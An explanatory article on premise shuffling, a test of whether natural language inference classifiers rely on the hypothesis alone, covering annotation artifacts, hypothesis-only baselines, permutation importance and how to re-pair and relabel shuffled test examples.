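# Premise shuffling: testing whether a sentence-pair classifier depends on one sentence, and reading the result

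## Sentence-pair classification and the hypothesis-only problem

A sentence-pair classifier reads two texts and labels the relation between them. Premise shuffling tests whether such a classifier depends on both texts or gets its answers largely from one. The standard setting for the test is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis.

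NLI datasets usually have three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction means that it is definitely false, and neutral covers everything in between. The same premise can go with all three. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their workers the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example, with these hypotheses:

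| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The caption gives neither the dogs' age nor why they run. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

The label describes how the two sentences relate. "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption about dogs in a field, but not from one about a man asleep on a sofa. Someone who sees only the hypothesis should therefore have to guess, and would be right about a third of the time if the three labels are equally common.

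Other tasks also have paired inputs. In fact verification, the classifier judges a claim against a passage of evidence. In visual question answering, the input is an image and a question about it. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, treat visual question answering alongside NLI as a paired-input task. In both, one part may be enough to guess the answer. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, cite an early visual question answering dataset where a model that answers "yes" to every yes/no question, without looking at the image, gets 68% of them right.

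### How the hypotheses came to give labels away

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) from photo captions. They showed each caption, without the photo, to a worker on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced roughly 570,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) followed much the same procedure for the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI), described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations.

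This procedure makes the three labels equally common. It also strips the premises of nearly all information about the label. Every premise turns up three times, once with each label, so

P(entailment | premise) = P(neutral | premise) = P(contradiction | premise) = 1/3.

Tan and colleagues skipped a premise-only test of SNLI for this reason. In practice the balance is slightly off. Other workers checked about a tenth of SNLI's pairs, and for 6.8% of those the majority chose a different label from the one the writer intended. A classifier could gain very little from such a small deviation.

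The label could, however, influence the wording of the hypothesis, because the worker knew the label before writing it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. These are traces of how people made the data, and a model can use them to predict the label without the intended reasoning.

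Negation is the clearest example. The quickest way to write a false caption is to deny the true one, so a worker who sees a caption about a boy in a large pool writes that nobody is in a pool. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all in examples labeled contradiction. Using smoothed counts, Tan and colleagues put the odds of contradiction for this phrase at 222 to 1. They found a weaker pattern in MultiNLI, where the odds for "and never" are 8 to 1.

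"Nobody is" appears in only about one in a hundred SNLI contradictions, so a classifier that used only this phrase would barely beat guessing. Most of the gain over guessing comes from many smaller cues. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses tend to use general words, such as "animal" for "dog" and "outdoors" for "beach". Neutral ones tend to add a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". "Sleeping" signals contradiction because it rules out almost any activity a photo might show, and so does "cat", probably because so many of the photos are of dogs. Length is also a cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some of these patterns may come from the annotators' instructions, whose one worked example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose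 clause.

All of these examples are labeled correctly. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict the caption about the boy. The problem is the label distribution, because too few hypotheses with "nobody" have a label other than contradiction.

Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, describe a general trade-off: asking workers to write one new sentence per label removes label leakage from the sentence they are given but tends to introduce it into the sentence they write. The written sentence is usually the hypothesis, but in their copy of FEVER, a fact-verification dataset based on Wikipedia, the premises leaked the label. A classifier that saw only premises reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the most common label. Anyone planning to test a new dataset should first find out which sentence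 in each pair people wrote to fit a label.

### The hypothesis-only baseline

To measure how much the hypotheses alone reveal about the labels, researchers train and test a separate classifier, called a hypothesis-only baseline, without the premises. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried this on ten datasets and compared each score with that of always choosing the most common label. Their classifier did clearly better on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets where people had written hypotheses to fit a label. There was no gain on SICK, where workers judged ready-made pairs. This fits the account above, but in one dataset, which its makers had generated automatically from other annotations, the hypotheses also revealed a lot about the labels.

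In the same year, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier without the premises and got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, against a chance level of about 33%. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf tool that uses little more than which words and word pairs occur.

Later classifiers are far larger. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) checked their new dataset by running the baseline with T5-XXL, a pretrained language model from Google.

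| Source | Hypothesis-only classifier | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues, 2018 | fastText | 67.0% | 53.9% / 52.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues, 2018 | InferSent | 69.0% | 55.5% / 55.2% |
| Saxon and colleagues, 2021 | RoBERTa-large | 71.6% | 59.8% / 60.9% |
| Havaldar and colleagues, 2025 | T5-XXL | 70.9% | 64.2% |

*Where MultiNLI has two figures, the left one is for kinds of text that also occur in the training data and the right one for kinds that do not.*

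The hypothesis-only score on SNLI has hardly changed in seven years, which suggests that even the simple classifiers of 2018 had picked up most of the label cues in the hypotheses. The MultiNLI score has risen by about ten points, so the early figures understated the leak, presumably because cues in more varied text are harder to pick up from word counts. A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower bound that depends on the classifier, and a low score from a weak classifier does not show that a dataset is free of such cues. Román Jaimes, for example, got only 61.6% on SNLI with a small model, ELECTRA-Small, which is below fastText's score from 2018.

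In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave nearly the same SNLI instructions to the language models GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the responses. The classifiers scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% on the matching portion of the human-written SNLI. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. The label cues in the hypotheses seem to come at least as much from asking for a sentence that fits a given label as from hurried crowd workers.

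### What the baseline leaves open

These scores describe datasets, showing that a classifier could label many pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. They don't show whether a classifier trained on both sentences does so, because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, the baseline is a different model. It had no premises to learn from, so it had to rely on the artifacts. A classifier trained on both sentences could have learned to use the premise instead.

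A two-sentence classifier may compare the sentences even on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier also gets right, so the hypothesis-only baseline doesn't show how it reached those answers. Researchers have often read more into the baseline than this. Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% (blind guessing) and the hypothesis-only 61.6% likely rests on spurious correlations. This is a sound warning against comparing classifiers with blind guessing, but it doesn't follow that a two-sentence classifier relies on those correlations.

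Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), then scored ordinary two-sentence classifiers on each part. The best of these on SNLI scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part, and they concluded that such classifiers rely heavily on artifacts. The drop could also have another cause, since a hypothesis with an obvious cue may belong to a pair that is simple to judge by reading both sentences. And 72.7% is a high score for examples on which the hypothesis-only classifier scored zero by construction.

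Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make the objection most directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They compared two versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI. The version given only hypotheses scored 70%, and the version given both sentences scored 91%. The 21-point gap almost certainly comes from the premises, but it doesn't show whether the second version used the premise in examples that both got right. So they rewrote 300 SNLI premises by hand to change the correct label, leaving the hypotheses the same. They chose examples that a simple classifier or the hypothesis-only RoBERTa had already got right. The two-sentence RoBERTa gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For changes from neutral to entailment, it did so in only 42%, which does not fit well with the title's unqualified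 "they don't". Still, a classifier that ignored premises could not have produced these results.

### Premise shuffling

Rewriting premises by hand is slow. Premise shuffling puts the same question to the finished classifier using only the test set, and it requires no retraining. The tester gives each hypothesis a premise from another example, leaves the label with the hypothesis, and measures accuracy again. Accuracy on the pairs as people wrote them is the original accuracy, and accuracy on the re-paired examples is the shuffled accuracy. With three examples from SNLI the operation looks like this:

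| Hypothesis | Label (stays) | Original premise | Premise after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some men are playing a sport. | entailment | A soccer game with multiple males playing. | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. |
| A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. | neutral | A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella. | A soccer game with multiple males playing. |
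| The man is sleeping. | contradiction | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella. |

After the shuffle, each hypothesis keeps its original label, which may be wrong for the new pair. For example, a pair may still be labelled entailment even though "a man inspects a uniform" does not entail "some men are playing a sport". A classifier that used only the hypothesis, having learned for instance that "sleeping" means contradiction, would give the same answers before and after the shuffle, so its accuracy would not change. Tan and colleagues ran an early version of this test on SNLI and got accuracies above one third on the shuffled pairs.

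Three other operations have similar names. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffle the words within each sentence but keep the pairs together, which tests whether a classifier depends on word order. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, swap the premise and hypothesis within each pair, reasoning that a contradiction should still hold after the swap, while an entailment generally should not. Permuting labels keeps each sentence pair intact and randomly reassigns the labels among the examples, which shows what score to expect when text and label are unrelated.

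## How to set up and run the shuffle

The tester first has to choose between shuffling the test set and shuffling the training set. The shuffle described so far uses the test set and examines a finished classifier. Shuffling the training set produces a new classifier, whose score shows what it could learn when the premises had nothing to do with the labels. The two procedures can give very different scores on the same dataset.

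### Test time or training time

Tan and colleagues report both kinds of score for SNLI. A classifier trained on hypotheses alone scored 64%, which indicates how much SNLI's hypotheses reveal about the labels. They also trained ESIM, a neural network that compares the two sentences piece by piece. Its score fell from 88% on the original test pairs to 40.5% after they shuffled the test premises, which describes how ESIM behaves when the premise is wrong. The score of a simpler network, which compresses each sentence into a single vector before comparing them, fell from 70% to 50%.

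Test-time shuffling predates these datasets. In the 2001 paper *Random Forests*, the statistician Leo Breiman used it to find out which input variables a random forest depends on. A random forest classifies by a vote among many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the training examples. For each tree, Breiman took the examples the tree had not seen, randomly permuted the values of one variable among them, and ran them through the tree again. The rise in the forest's error measured that variable's importance. Statisticians call this permutation importance, and premise shuffling applies the same operation to the premise.

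Shuffling and retraining can give different results, as one of Breiman's examples shows. In a diabetes dataset, permuting variable 8 raised the error more than permuting any other variable except variable 2. Yet a forest trained on variables 2 and 8 had an error of 29.4%, hardly better than the 29.7% of a forest trained on variable 2 alone. The full forest used variable 8, but because the two variables carry some of the same information, a forest trained without variable 8 could have got much of that information from variable 2.

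Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the idea into a formal definition. They hold a trained model *f* fixed and compare two expected errors:

reliance of *f* on an input = e_switch(*f*) / e_orig(*f*)

Here e_orig is the error on the original examples, and e_switch is the error after replacing one input with one from an unrelated example, keeping the other inputs and the correct answer the same. If the ratio e_switch/e_orig is 1, the replacement does not affect the error. If it is 2, the error doubles. ESIM's error rose from 12% to 59.5%, a ratio of about 5, and the simpler network's rose from 30% to 50%, a ratio of about 1.7. Fisher and colleagues note that a difference would work as well as a ratio.

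They distinguish this measure from the common practice of training one model with the input and another without it, then comparing the results. Because that comparison involves two models, it has the same limit as the hypothesis-only baseline. Román Jaimes compared ELECTRA-Small models this way on SNLI. The model trained on both sentences scored 89.4%, almost 28 points more than the one trained on the hypothesis alone.

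Shuffling before training belongs with these two-model comparisons. Its advantage over deleting the premise is that the classifier's design and input format stay the same. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, used it on reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a passage. To test how well a model could do from the passage alone, they assigned the questions at random and left each passage with its answer. The resulting models got more than half of the answers right on 14 of the 20 artificial tasks in the bAbI collection. On one task, the passage-only model scored 60%, compared with 39% for a model that had the right questions. On SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text from the passage, the passage-only model scored 14.8 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 79.1 for the full model.

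### Why shuffled training data is not an uninformed baseline

*Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model trained on shuffled inputs does not necessarily ignore its inputs. Permuting the training data breaks the link between inputs and labels in that data, but the model still receives the real input at test time and may be able to use it.

Their counterexample has one input and one label, which always agree. Both are 1 in two thirds of cases and −1 in the rest. A very simple learner counts to find the most common input value and the most common label, then assumes that the two go together. Shuffling the inputs changes neither count, so with enough data the learner almost always arrives at the perfect rule, even though each input in its training data is unrelated to its label.

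Gressmann and colleagues conclude that an uninformed baseline should be a constant predictor, which ignores the input and always gives the same prediction. For classification, the best constant prediction is the frequency of each label. They prove that, under suitable ways of scoring probabilities, a model can beat the best constant prediction only if the input and the label are statistically dependent. No such theorem holds for the permuted version. They add that mistakenly using the permuted version is not very harmful in practice, since a baseline that is too strong makes real models look worse.

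Their trick would not work on SNLI, where the three labels are equally common, so there is no "more common" label to match. A model is more likely to use the premises because of its pretraining. A language model may already be able to compare two sentences before it is trained on shuffled pairs, and that training may not remove the ability completely. If the tester then gives it the original test pairs, some of its accuracy could come from the premises. Shuffling the premises in the test set as well prevents this, because the test premise is then unrelated to the label and accuracy above chance has to come from the hypothesis.

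### Swapped premises as a training method

Researchers have also put swapped premises into the training data to make a classifier rely less on the hypothesis. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, started from the usual training objective, which is to maximize p(y | P, H), the probability of the label y given the premise P and the hypothesis H. A classifier can do well on this by using artifacts in H. They preferred to maximize p(P | y, H), the probability of the premise given the label and the hypothesis, because artifacts in the hypothesis do not help to identify a premise. By Bayes' rule,

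log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H).

They treated the middle term as a constant, on the assumption that premise and hypothesis are independent when the label is unknown. This is doubtful for SNLI, where a hypothesis about dogs usually comes from a caption about dogs. The last term lowers the score when the hypothesis alone makes the label predictable. One of their two methods estimates it with random premises P′:

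p(y | H) = average over P′ of p(y | P′, H).

In training, a fraction of the pairs had their premise replaced with one from another example but kept their label. The final layers learned to predict the label from these pairs as usual. The hypothesis encoder received the same training signal with its sign reversed, so it learned to remove the information that made the prediction possible. The premise encoder was not trained on these pairs.

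The method worked on a toy problem in which a premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, an extra letter *c* marked every entailed hypothesis. An ordinary classifier learned to rely on the *c* and got 50% on test pairs without it. With strong enough settings, the swapped-premise classifier got 100%, but training failed when too many of the premises were random.

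The results on real datasets were mixed. Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and tested on 12 target datasets, choosing the best settings for each target. Training with swapped premises beat ordinary training on five of them, by as much as 31 points on SICK. Accuracy on SNLI fell by 11.2 points on average, from 84.2%. The version that gained 17 points on one target lost almost 50 on SNLI. Their other method estimates p(y | H) with a separate hypothesis-only classifier. It beat ordinary training on nine targets, mostly by small margins, and lowered SNLI accuracy by about one point.

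In a companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019), the same team chose the settings for SNLI itself. With those settings, swapped premises lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 78.3% on the full test set and from 68.0% to 55.6% on its hard part, the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. If the method had removed only artifacts, the hard part should have lost the least accuracy, but it lost twice as much as the full set. The paper suggests that the hard part may still contain artifacts, or that the network may have lost useful information about the hypothesis. The team favors the first explanation because one version of the method cut the association between contradiction predictions and cue words such as "sleeping" and "nobody" by 43% to 88%. That finding is also compatible with a loss of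 useful information, and the large drop on the hard examples makes such a loss likely.

A reviewer of that paper pointed out another problem. The method penalizes the classifier for giving a swapped pair its original label, but that label can still be correct, because a neutral hypothesis may well stay neutral when its premise changes. The reviewer suggested swapping premises only in entailment and contradiction examples.

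A classifier trained in this way can be expected to have low accuracy on the test-time shuffle, because the training was designed to produce that result. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned to compare the sentences.

### Which label to score against

Every re-paired example has two candidate labels: the label y_i that came with hypothesis *i*, and the label of the donor, the example that supplied the new premise. In the earlier SNLI example, the neutral hypothesis about a woman in a fairy costume received the soccer premise from an entailment example. If the classifier answers "contradiction", its answer matches neither label.

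Write π(i) for the number of the donor that supplies hypothesis *i* with its new premise. One set of predictions then gives two scores:

- hypothesis-label score = share of examples where f(P_π(i), H_i) = y_i
- premise-label score = share of examples where f(P_π(i), H_i) = y_π(i)

Random re-pairing makes the new premise unrelated to y_i, so a hypothesis-label score above chance has to come from the hypothesis. For the premise-label score, the hypothesis is the unrelated sentence, so a result above chance has to come from the premise. "Shuffled accuracy" on its own means the hypothesis-label score.

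Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, shuffled each input separately for visual question answering. LXMERT, a large model pretrained on images with text, answered 69.0% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% when they permuted the images and left each answer with its question, and to 27.4% when they permuted the questions and left each answer with its image. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 31.4%. The difference between the two shuffles was much larger for CSS, a model built for a version of the dataset with different answer frequencies in the training and test data. On yes/no questions, CSS scored 83.1% with the original pairs, 82.5% with the wrong images, and 43.8% with the wrong questions, so either shuffled score alone would have been misleading.

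Each premise in SNLI occurs once with every label, so the premise-label score should be close to one third for any classifier. The score is more useful for a dataset whose premises can be used on their own to predict the label, such as the copy of FEVER that Saxon and colleagues examined.

The two scores are easy to confuse in code. If the labels accidentally move with the premises, the program reports the premise-label score as shuffled accuracy. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis would then appear to be at chance, when the test should show its accuracy unchanged.

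### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier. Switch off dropout (the random disabling of units during training) and any random sampling of outputs, so that the same pair always gets the same prediction.
2. Run the classifier on the original test pairs. Record every prediction and compute the original accuracy.
3. Choose a random seed and draw a random permutation π of the example numbers.
4. Look for hypotheses that have received their own premise again. Redraw or repair the permutation until there are none.
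5. Combine each hypothesis H_i with the premise P_π(i), using the same format as before, and run the classifier on the new pairs.
6. Score the predictions against the hypothesis's label, and separately against the premise's label.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new seeds and average the scores.
8. Save every prediction with its seed, example number, donor number, both labels and, if available, the probability of each label.

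The last step, saving the predictions, takes almost no effort and avoids a second run later. Two classifiers with the same shuffled accuracy may differ in how many individual predictions changed, and you need the saved predictions to count those changes.

Step 5 can go wrong when premises are long. Many classifiers cut off their input at a fixed length, so a longer premise may cause part of the hypothesis to be cut off. The shuffle would then change both sentences instead of only the premise. Shortening only the premise avoids this.

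The test should use examples that the classifier did not see in training, as Breiman's did, because a classifier may have memorized its training pairs. A permutation is slightly better than drawing a premise at random for each hypothesis, because it uses every premise exactly once and so keeps the overall mix of premises the same. Independent draws leave out about 37% of the premises and use some of the others several times.

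Fisher and colleagues describe a non-random version that combines every hypothesis with every premise except its own. For a test set of n examples, this takes n(n − 1) predictions, or about 100 million when n is 10,000, while five random permutations take 50,000. Gat and colleagues used five permutations per example, repeated the calculation five times, and found that the average settled quickly.

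### Keeping hypotheses away from their own premises

A random permutation usually leaves a few examples unshuffled. Each of the n hypotheses has a 1 in n chance of drawing its own row, so on average one example stays as it was, however large the test set. In SNLI the premise also occurs in two other rows. A hypothesis that draws either of those gets its own premise back, although the row number has changed. Its chance of an own-premise match is 3/n, and the expected number of matches is three. If premise *g* occurs in m_g rows, then in general

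expected share of own-premise matches = (sum of m_g²) / n².

In a test set of 10,000 examples, three hypotheses that are still paired with their original premise after shuffling make up 0.03% and have no visible effect. The share can be much larger when a program shuffles premises within each batch, the small group of examples that the classifier processes at once, because test files often list the three hypotheses for a premise next to each other. A batch of 32 then holds ten complete triplets and two rows of another, and the expected share of these matches is (10 × 9 + 4) / 32² = 9.2%.

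These matches raise the shuffled accuracy, because the classifier is answering original pairs. Take a classifier with an original accuracy of 90% that would score 34% on truly mismatched pairs. With 9.2% own-premise matches it would score about

0.908 × 34% + 0.092 × 90% = 39%.

A reader could easily mistake the extra five points for evidence that the classifier uses the hypothesis. The first precaution is therefore to shuffle the premises across the whole test set before dividing it into batches.

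To exclude the remaining matches, the program has to compare the text of the premises rather than their row numbers, and it should ignore differences in capitals and spacing. SNLI needs a stricter check because its captions come from a collection with about five captions per photo. Two differently worded premises may describe the same scene, and moving a hypothesis from one to the other barely changes the pair. SNLI's files identify the photo behind each caption, so the tester can exclude matches by photo.

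The simplest way to exclude matches is to redraw the whole permutation until none are left. With three rows per premise, about one permutation in twenty has no matches (the probability is roughly e⁻³), so this takes a fraction of a second. With ten rows per premise, the figure is about one in 22,000. A rotation is then faster:

```
put the premise groups in random order, keeping each group together
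k = number of rows in the largest group
s = random whole number from k to n - k
for each position i from 0 to n - 1:
    donor(i) = (i + s) mod n
```

Rows with the same premise are never more than k − 1 places apart, so a shift of at least k always leads to a different premise. The upper limit ensures the same for rows that wrap around the end of the list. The method works only if no group makes up more than half of the test set. Fisher and colleagues' estimator, which takes less computation, splits the data into two halves and exchanges the inputs between them. This is the special case where s is half of n, and it avoids matching a row with its own premise only if the rows are grouped by premise.

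### Random and matched re-pairing

A random new premise usually differs from the old one in topic, length and vocabulary, and the resulting pairs may be unlike anything in the training data. The tester can instead choose new premises that match the old ones in some of these properties. The choice of which properties to match also determines what information about the label can remain after the shuffle.

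| Re-pairing | Donor | What stays the same | Label information that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | any example with a different premise | the overall set of premises | none through the choice of premise |
| Topic-matched | an example whose premise has a similar topic | topic and some vocabulary | the original relation may still hold |
| Length-matched | an example whose premise is about as long | premise length | whatever premise length reveals |
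| Within-label | an example with the same label | the link between premises and labels | everything that premises alone reveal |

Random re-pairing removes both the shared topic and the specific relation between premise and hypothesis, while topic-matched re-pairing tries to remove only the relation. Statisticians faced the same choice with permutation importance. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) found that ordinary permutation unfairly favors variables that are correlated with others, and they developed a conditional permutation scheme in response. Premises and hypotheses are correlated in this sense because they normally share a topic.

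The tester can choose how closely the new premise matches the original. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) adds an adjustable threshold to the conditional method, which moves the measure between a variable's overall contribution and what it contributes beyond the other variables. For premises, a loose match such as "also about sports" is close to random re-pairing, while a very tight match may change almost nothing. If a caption about two dogs running through a field is replaced by one about a dog chasing a ball on a beach, "There are animals outdoors" is still entailed. A classifier that uses both sentences correctly would still give the original label, and the tester could mistake this for reliance on the hypothesis alone.

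The tester should match the new premise to the old premise, not to the hypothesis. Matching to the hypothesis selects premises that share its words, including any words that predict the label, so the new premise is no longer independent of the label.

Length matching is safer in SNLI, where premises of any length occur equally often with all three labels. In other datasets, the tester should first check whether premise length predicts the label. If long premises usually go with one label, they still will after length-matched re-pairing, and the shuffled accuracy will reflect that cue.

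Within-label re-pairing preserves the most label information. Each label keeps the same set of premises, so a classifier that used only the premise would have the same accuracy before and after. The hypothesis-label and premise-label scores are also identical, since both sentences come from examples with the same label, so you cannot tell from a high score which sentence produced it. Within-label re-pairing is therefore unsuitable as the main test, though it is useful as a follow-up.

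The reverse restriction, accepting only donors with a different label, also leaks information, though it may look like a more thorough shuffle. If premises reveal their own labels, each new premise rules out one of the three answers, so a classifier could learn nothing from the hypothesis and still, in principle, be right half of the time instead of a third.

Matching also makes it more likely that a hypothesis gets its own premise back, because it divides the test set into small pools. In a topic pool of four premises with three hypotheses each, a random permutation returns the original premise to a quarter of the hypotheses on average. The check in step 4 is then essential. A pool with only one premise has no valid donor, so the tester can either merge it with a neighboring pool or leave its examples out. A tester who leaves them out has to compute the original accuracy on the same reduced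 set.

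## What the correct label is after re-pairing

A classifier that compared the two sentences perfectly would get a low score on the shuffle, because the old labels are usually wrong for the new pairs. If a classifier answers "entailment" for the hypothesis about men playing a sport and the caption about a man inspecting a uniform, the answer is wrong, but it counts as correct in the shuffled accuracy. Shuffled accuracy therefore measures how often the predictions match the old labels. To measure how often the predictions are correct, the tester needs a new label for each pair.

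By the plain definition, the new label is nearly always neutral. A caption about a uniform neither implies nor rules out that some men somewhere are playing a sport. But SNLI uses a narrower definition, under which many unrelated captions contradict each other.

### Same event or different events

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they describe different ones, since both can then be true. A dataset needs one rule for all such pairs. If the rule doesn't assume that both sentences describe the same event, only sweeping universal statements can contradict each other. But if it does, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment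 to the US Supreme Court. Entailment depends on a similar choice, since "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" refers to New York.

SNLI's creators chose to assume that both sentences describe the same event, and they used photo captions to make this assumption natural. A worker who read "A dog is lying in the grass" could assume the dog was the photo's main subject and write a false caption about the same dog. The assumption produces odd labels when the captions have little in common. All five annotators chose contradiction for the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, point out that the label would probably be neutral without the assumption, because the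 two sentences most likely describe different events.

The race car and the lonely road could easily be a shuffled pair. For the three re-paired examples shown earlier, the two rules give these labels:

| Hypothesis (old label) | New premise | Different events | Same photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some men are playing a sport. (entailment) | A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | neutral | probably contradiction |
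| A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. (neutral) | A soccer game with multiple males playing. | neutral | probably contradiction |
| The man is sleeping. (contradiction) | A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella. | neutral | contradiction, or neutral if a man could be asleep in the background |

One old label is still correct under the first rule, and perhaps a different one under the second.

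Annotators can learn to apply such a rule consistently. Williams and colleagues expected trouble with MultiNLI because most of its premises do not describe a photo, but after some trial rounds and discussions with the annotators, agreement was nearly the same as for SNLI. Those annotators, however, were judging hypotheses written for the premise they were shown. Chen and colleagues examined 500 SNLI pairs and 500 MultiNLI pairs, each relabeled by 100 people who were not told to assume a single event. In almost half of the pairs, it was unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same thing, and for those pairs the majority was more likely to choose neutral.

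*INFERES* (Kovatchev and Taulé, 2022), a Spanish NLI corpus, also provides a direct check of re-paired sentences. Kovatchev and Taulé made most of its neutral examples by re-pairing. They matched premises with hypotheses written for other premises, on the same topic or a different one. They also matched premises and hypotheses with random sentences from Wikipedia passages on the same topic. One of the students who had written hypotheses for the corpus then checked 240 of the pairs and judged 237 neutral, two entailment and one contradiction, even though 55% of the pairs had some connection in meaning, such as a shared topic or name.

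The result does not carry over to SNLI, where both sentences are read as captions of one photo and two unrelated captions often cannot both be true. Under the InferES guidelines, a contradiction had to be explicit, and writers could not rely on the two sentences describing the same event. The InferES premises came from encyclopedia articles on subjects such as Columbus and the European Union, and two unrelated statements about Columbus can easily both be true.

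### Default labels

A classifier's default label, the one it tends to give to unrelated sentences, depends heavily on its training data. Chen and colleagues built RefNLI, a benchmark of 1,143 pairs, each with a factual claim and a Wikipedia sentence from a page about something else. They judged 905 of the pairs neutral. They then trained the same language model, T5-large, on different datasets and measured how many of the neutral pairs it labeled neutral. The datasets included FEVER and VitaminC, which are for fact verification, and ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a classifier.

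| Model and training data | Neutral pairs recognized |
|---|---|
| T5-large, SNLI | 22% |
| T5-large, MultiNLI | 42% |
| T5-large, all five datasets | 54% |
| T5-large, FEVER | 67% |
| T5-large, ANLI | 67% |
| T5-large, VitaminC | 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, eight examples in the prompt | 90% |

The reported precision and recall imply that the model trained on SNLI labeled about three quarters of the neutral pairs as contradictions and fewer than one in twenty as entailments. A classifier that had learned SNLI's single-event rule would make these same errors. The model trained on FEVER instead produced more false entailments than false contradictions.

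All of these models would probably do better on random pairs. Chen and colleagues found the Wikipedia sentences by keyword search, so many looked relevant, and kept only pairs that another NLI classifier had labeled entailment or contradiction. The differences between training sets are more informative than the percentages.

They also showed that changing the training data can shift the default. They filtered the combined training set, removing entailment and contradiction examples whose sentences shared very few words, because they thought many of these labels depended on the single-event assumption. The model then labeled 69% of neutral pairs correctly, up from 54%.

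Two classifiers may therefore use the premise equally well on real pairs but label shuffled pairs differently. An SNLI classifier that labels nearly every shuffled pair "contradiction" is applying the rule in its training data, but its accuracy on shuffled pairs will be at chance, as it would be with any single label.

### Relabeling the pairs

Under either rule, an unrelated premise hardly ever entails the hypothesis. A tester can therefore merge neutral and contradiction into "not entailed", give every re-paired example that label, and count each "entailment" answer as an error. The tester can then measure correctness without deciding whether the two sentences describe the same event.

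McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with large language models in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They used Levy/Holt, a dataset in which the premise and hypothesis each have one predicate (roughly, a verb phrase) and name the same two entities. They replaced the premise's predicate with a random one from another premise and kept the entities. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis was still "George Bush is a politician from Texas". To keep the sentences natural, they used only predicates that fit the same types of entity, here a person and a place.

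Keeping the entities makes the new premise much closer to the hypothesis than a random caption, so it sometimes entails the hypothesis by accident. McKenna and colleagues checked the new pairs by hand and found 86.6% not entailed, 9.6% entailed and 3.8% undecided. Their scoring would therefore mark a perfect model wrong on nearly a tenth of the pairs. In the InferES check the figure was under 1%. Anyone who relabels topic-matched pairs should check a sample by hand.

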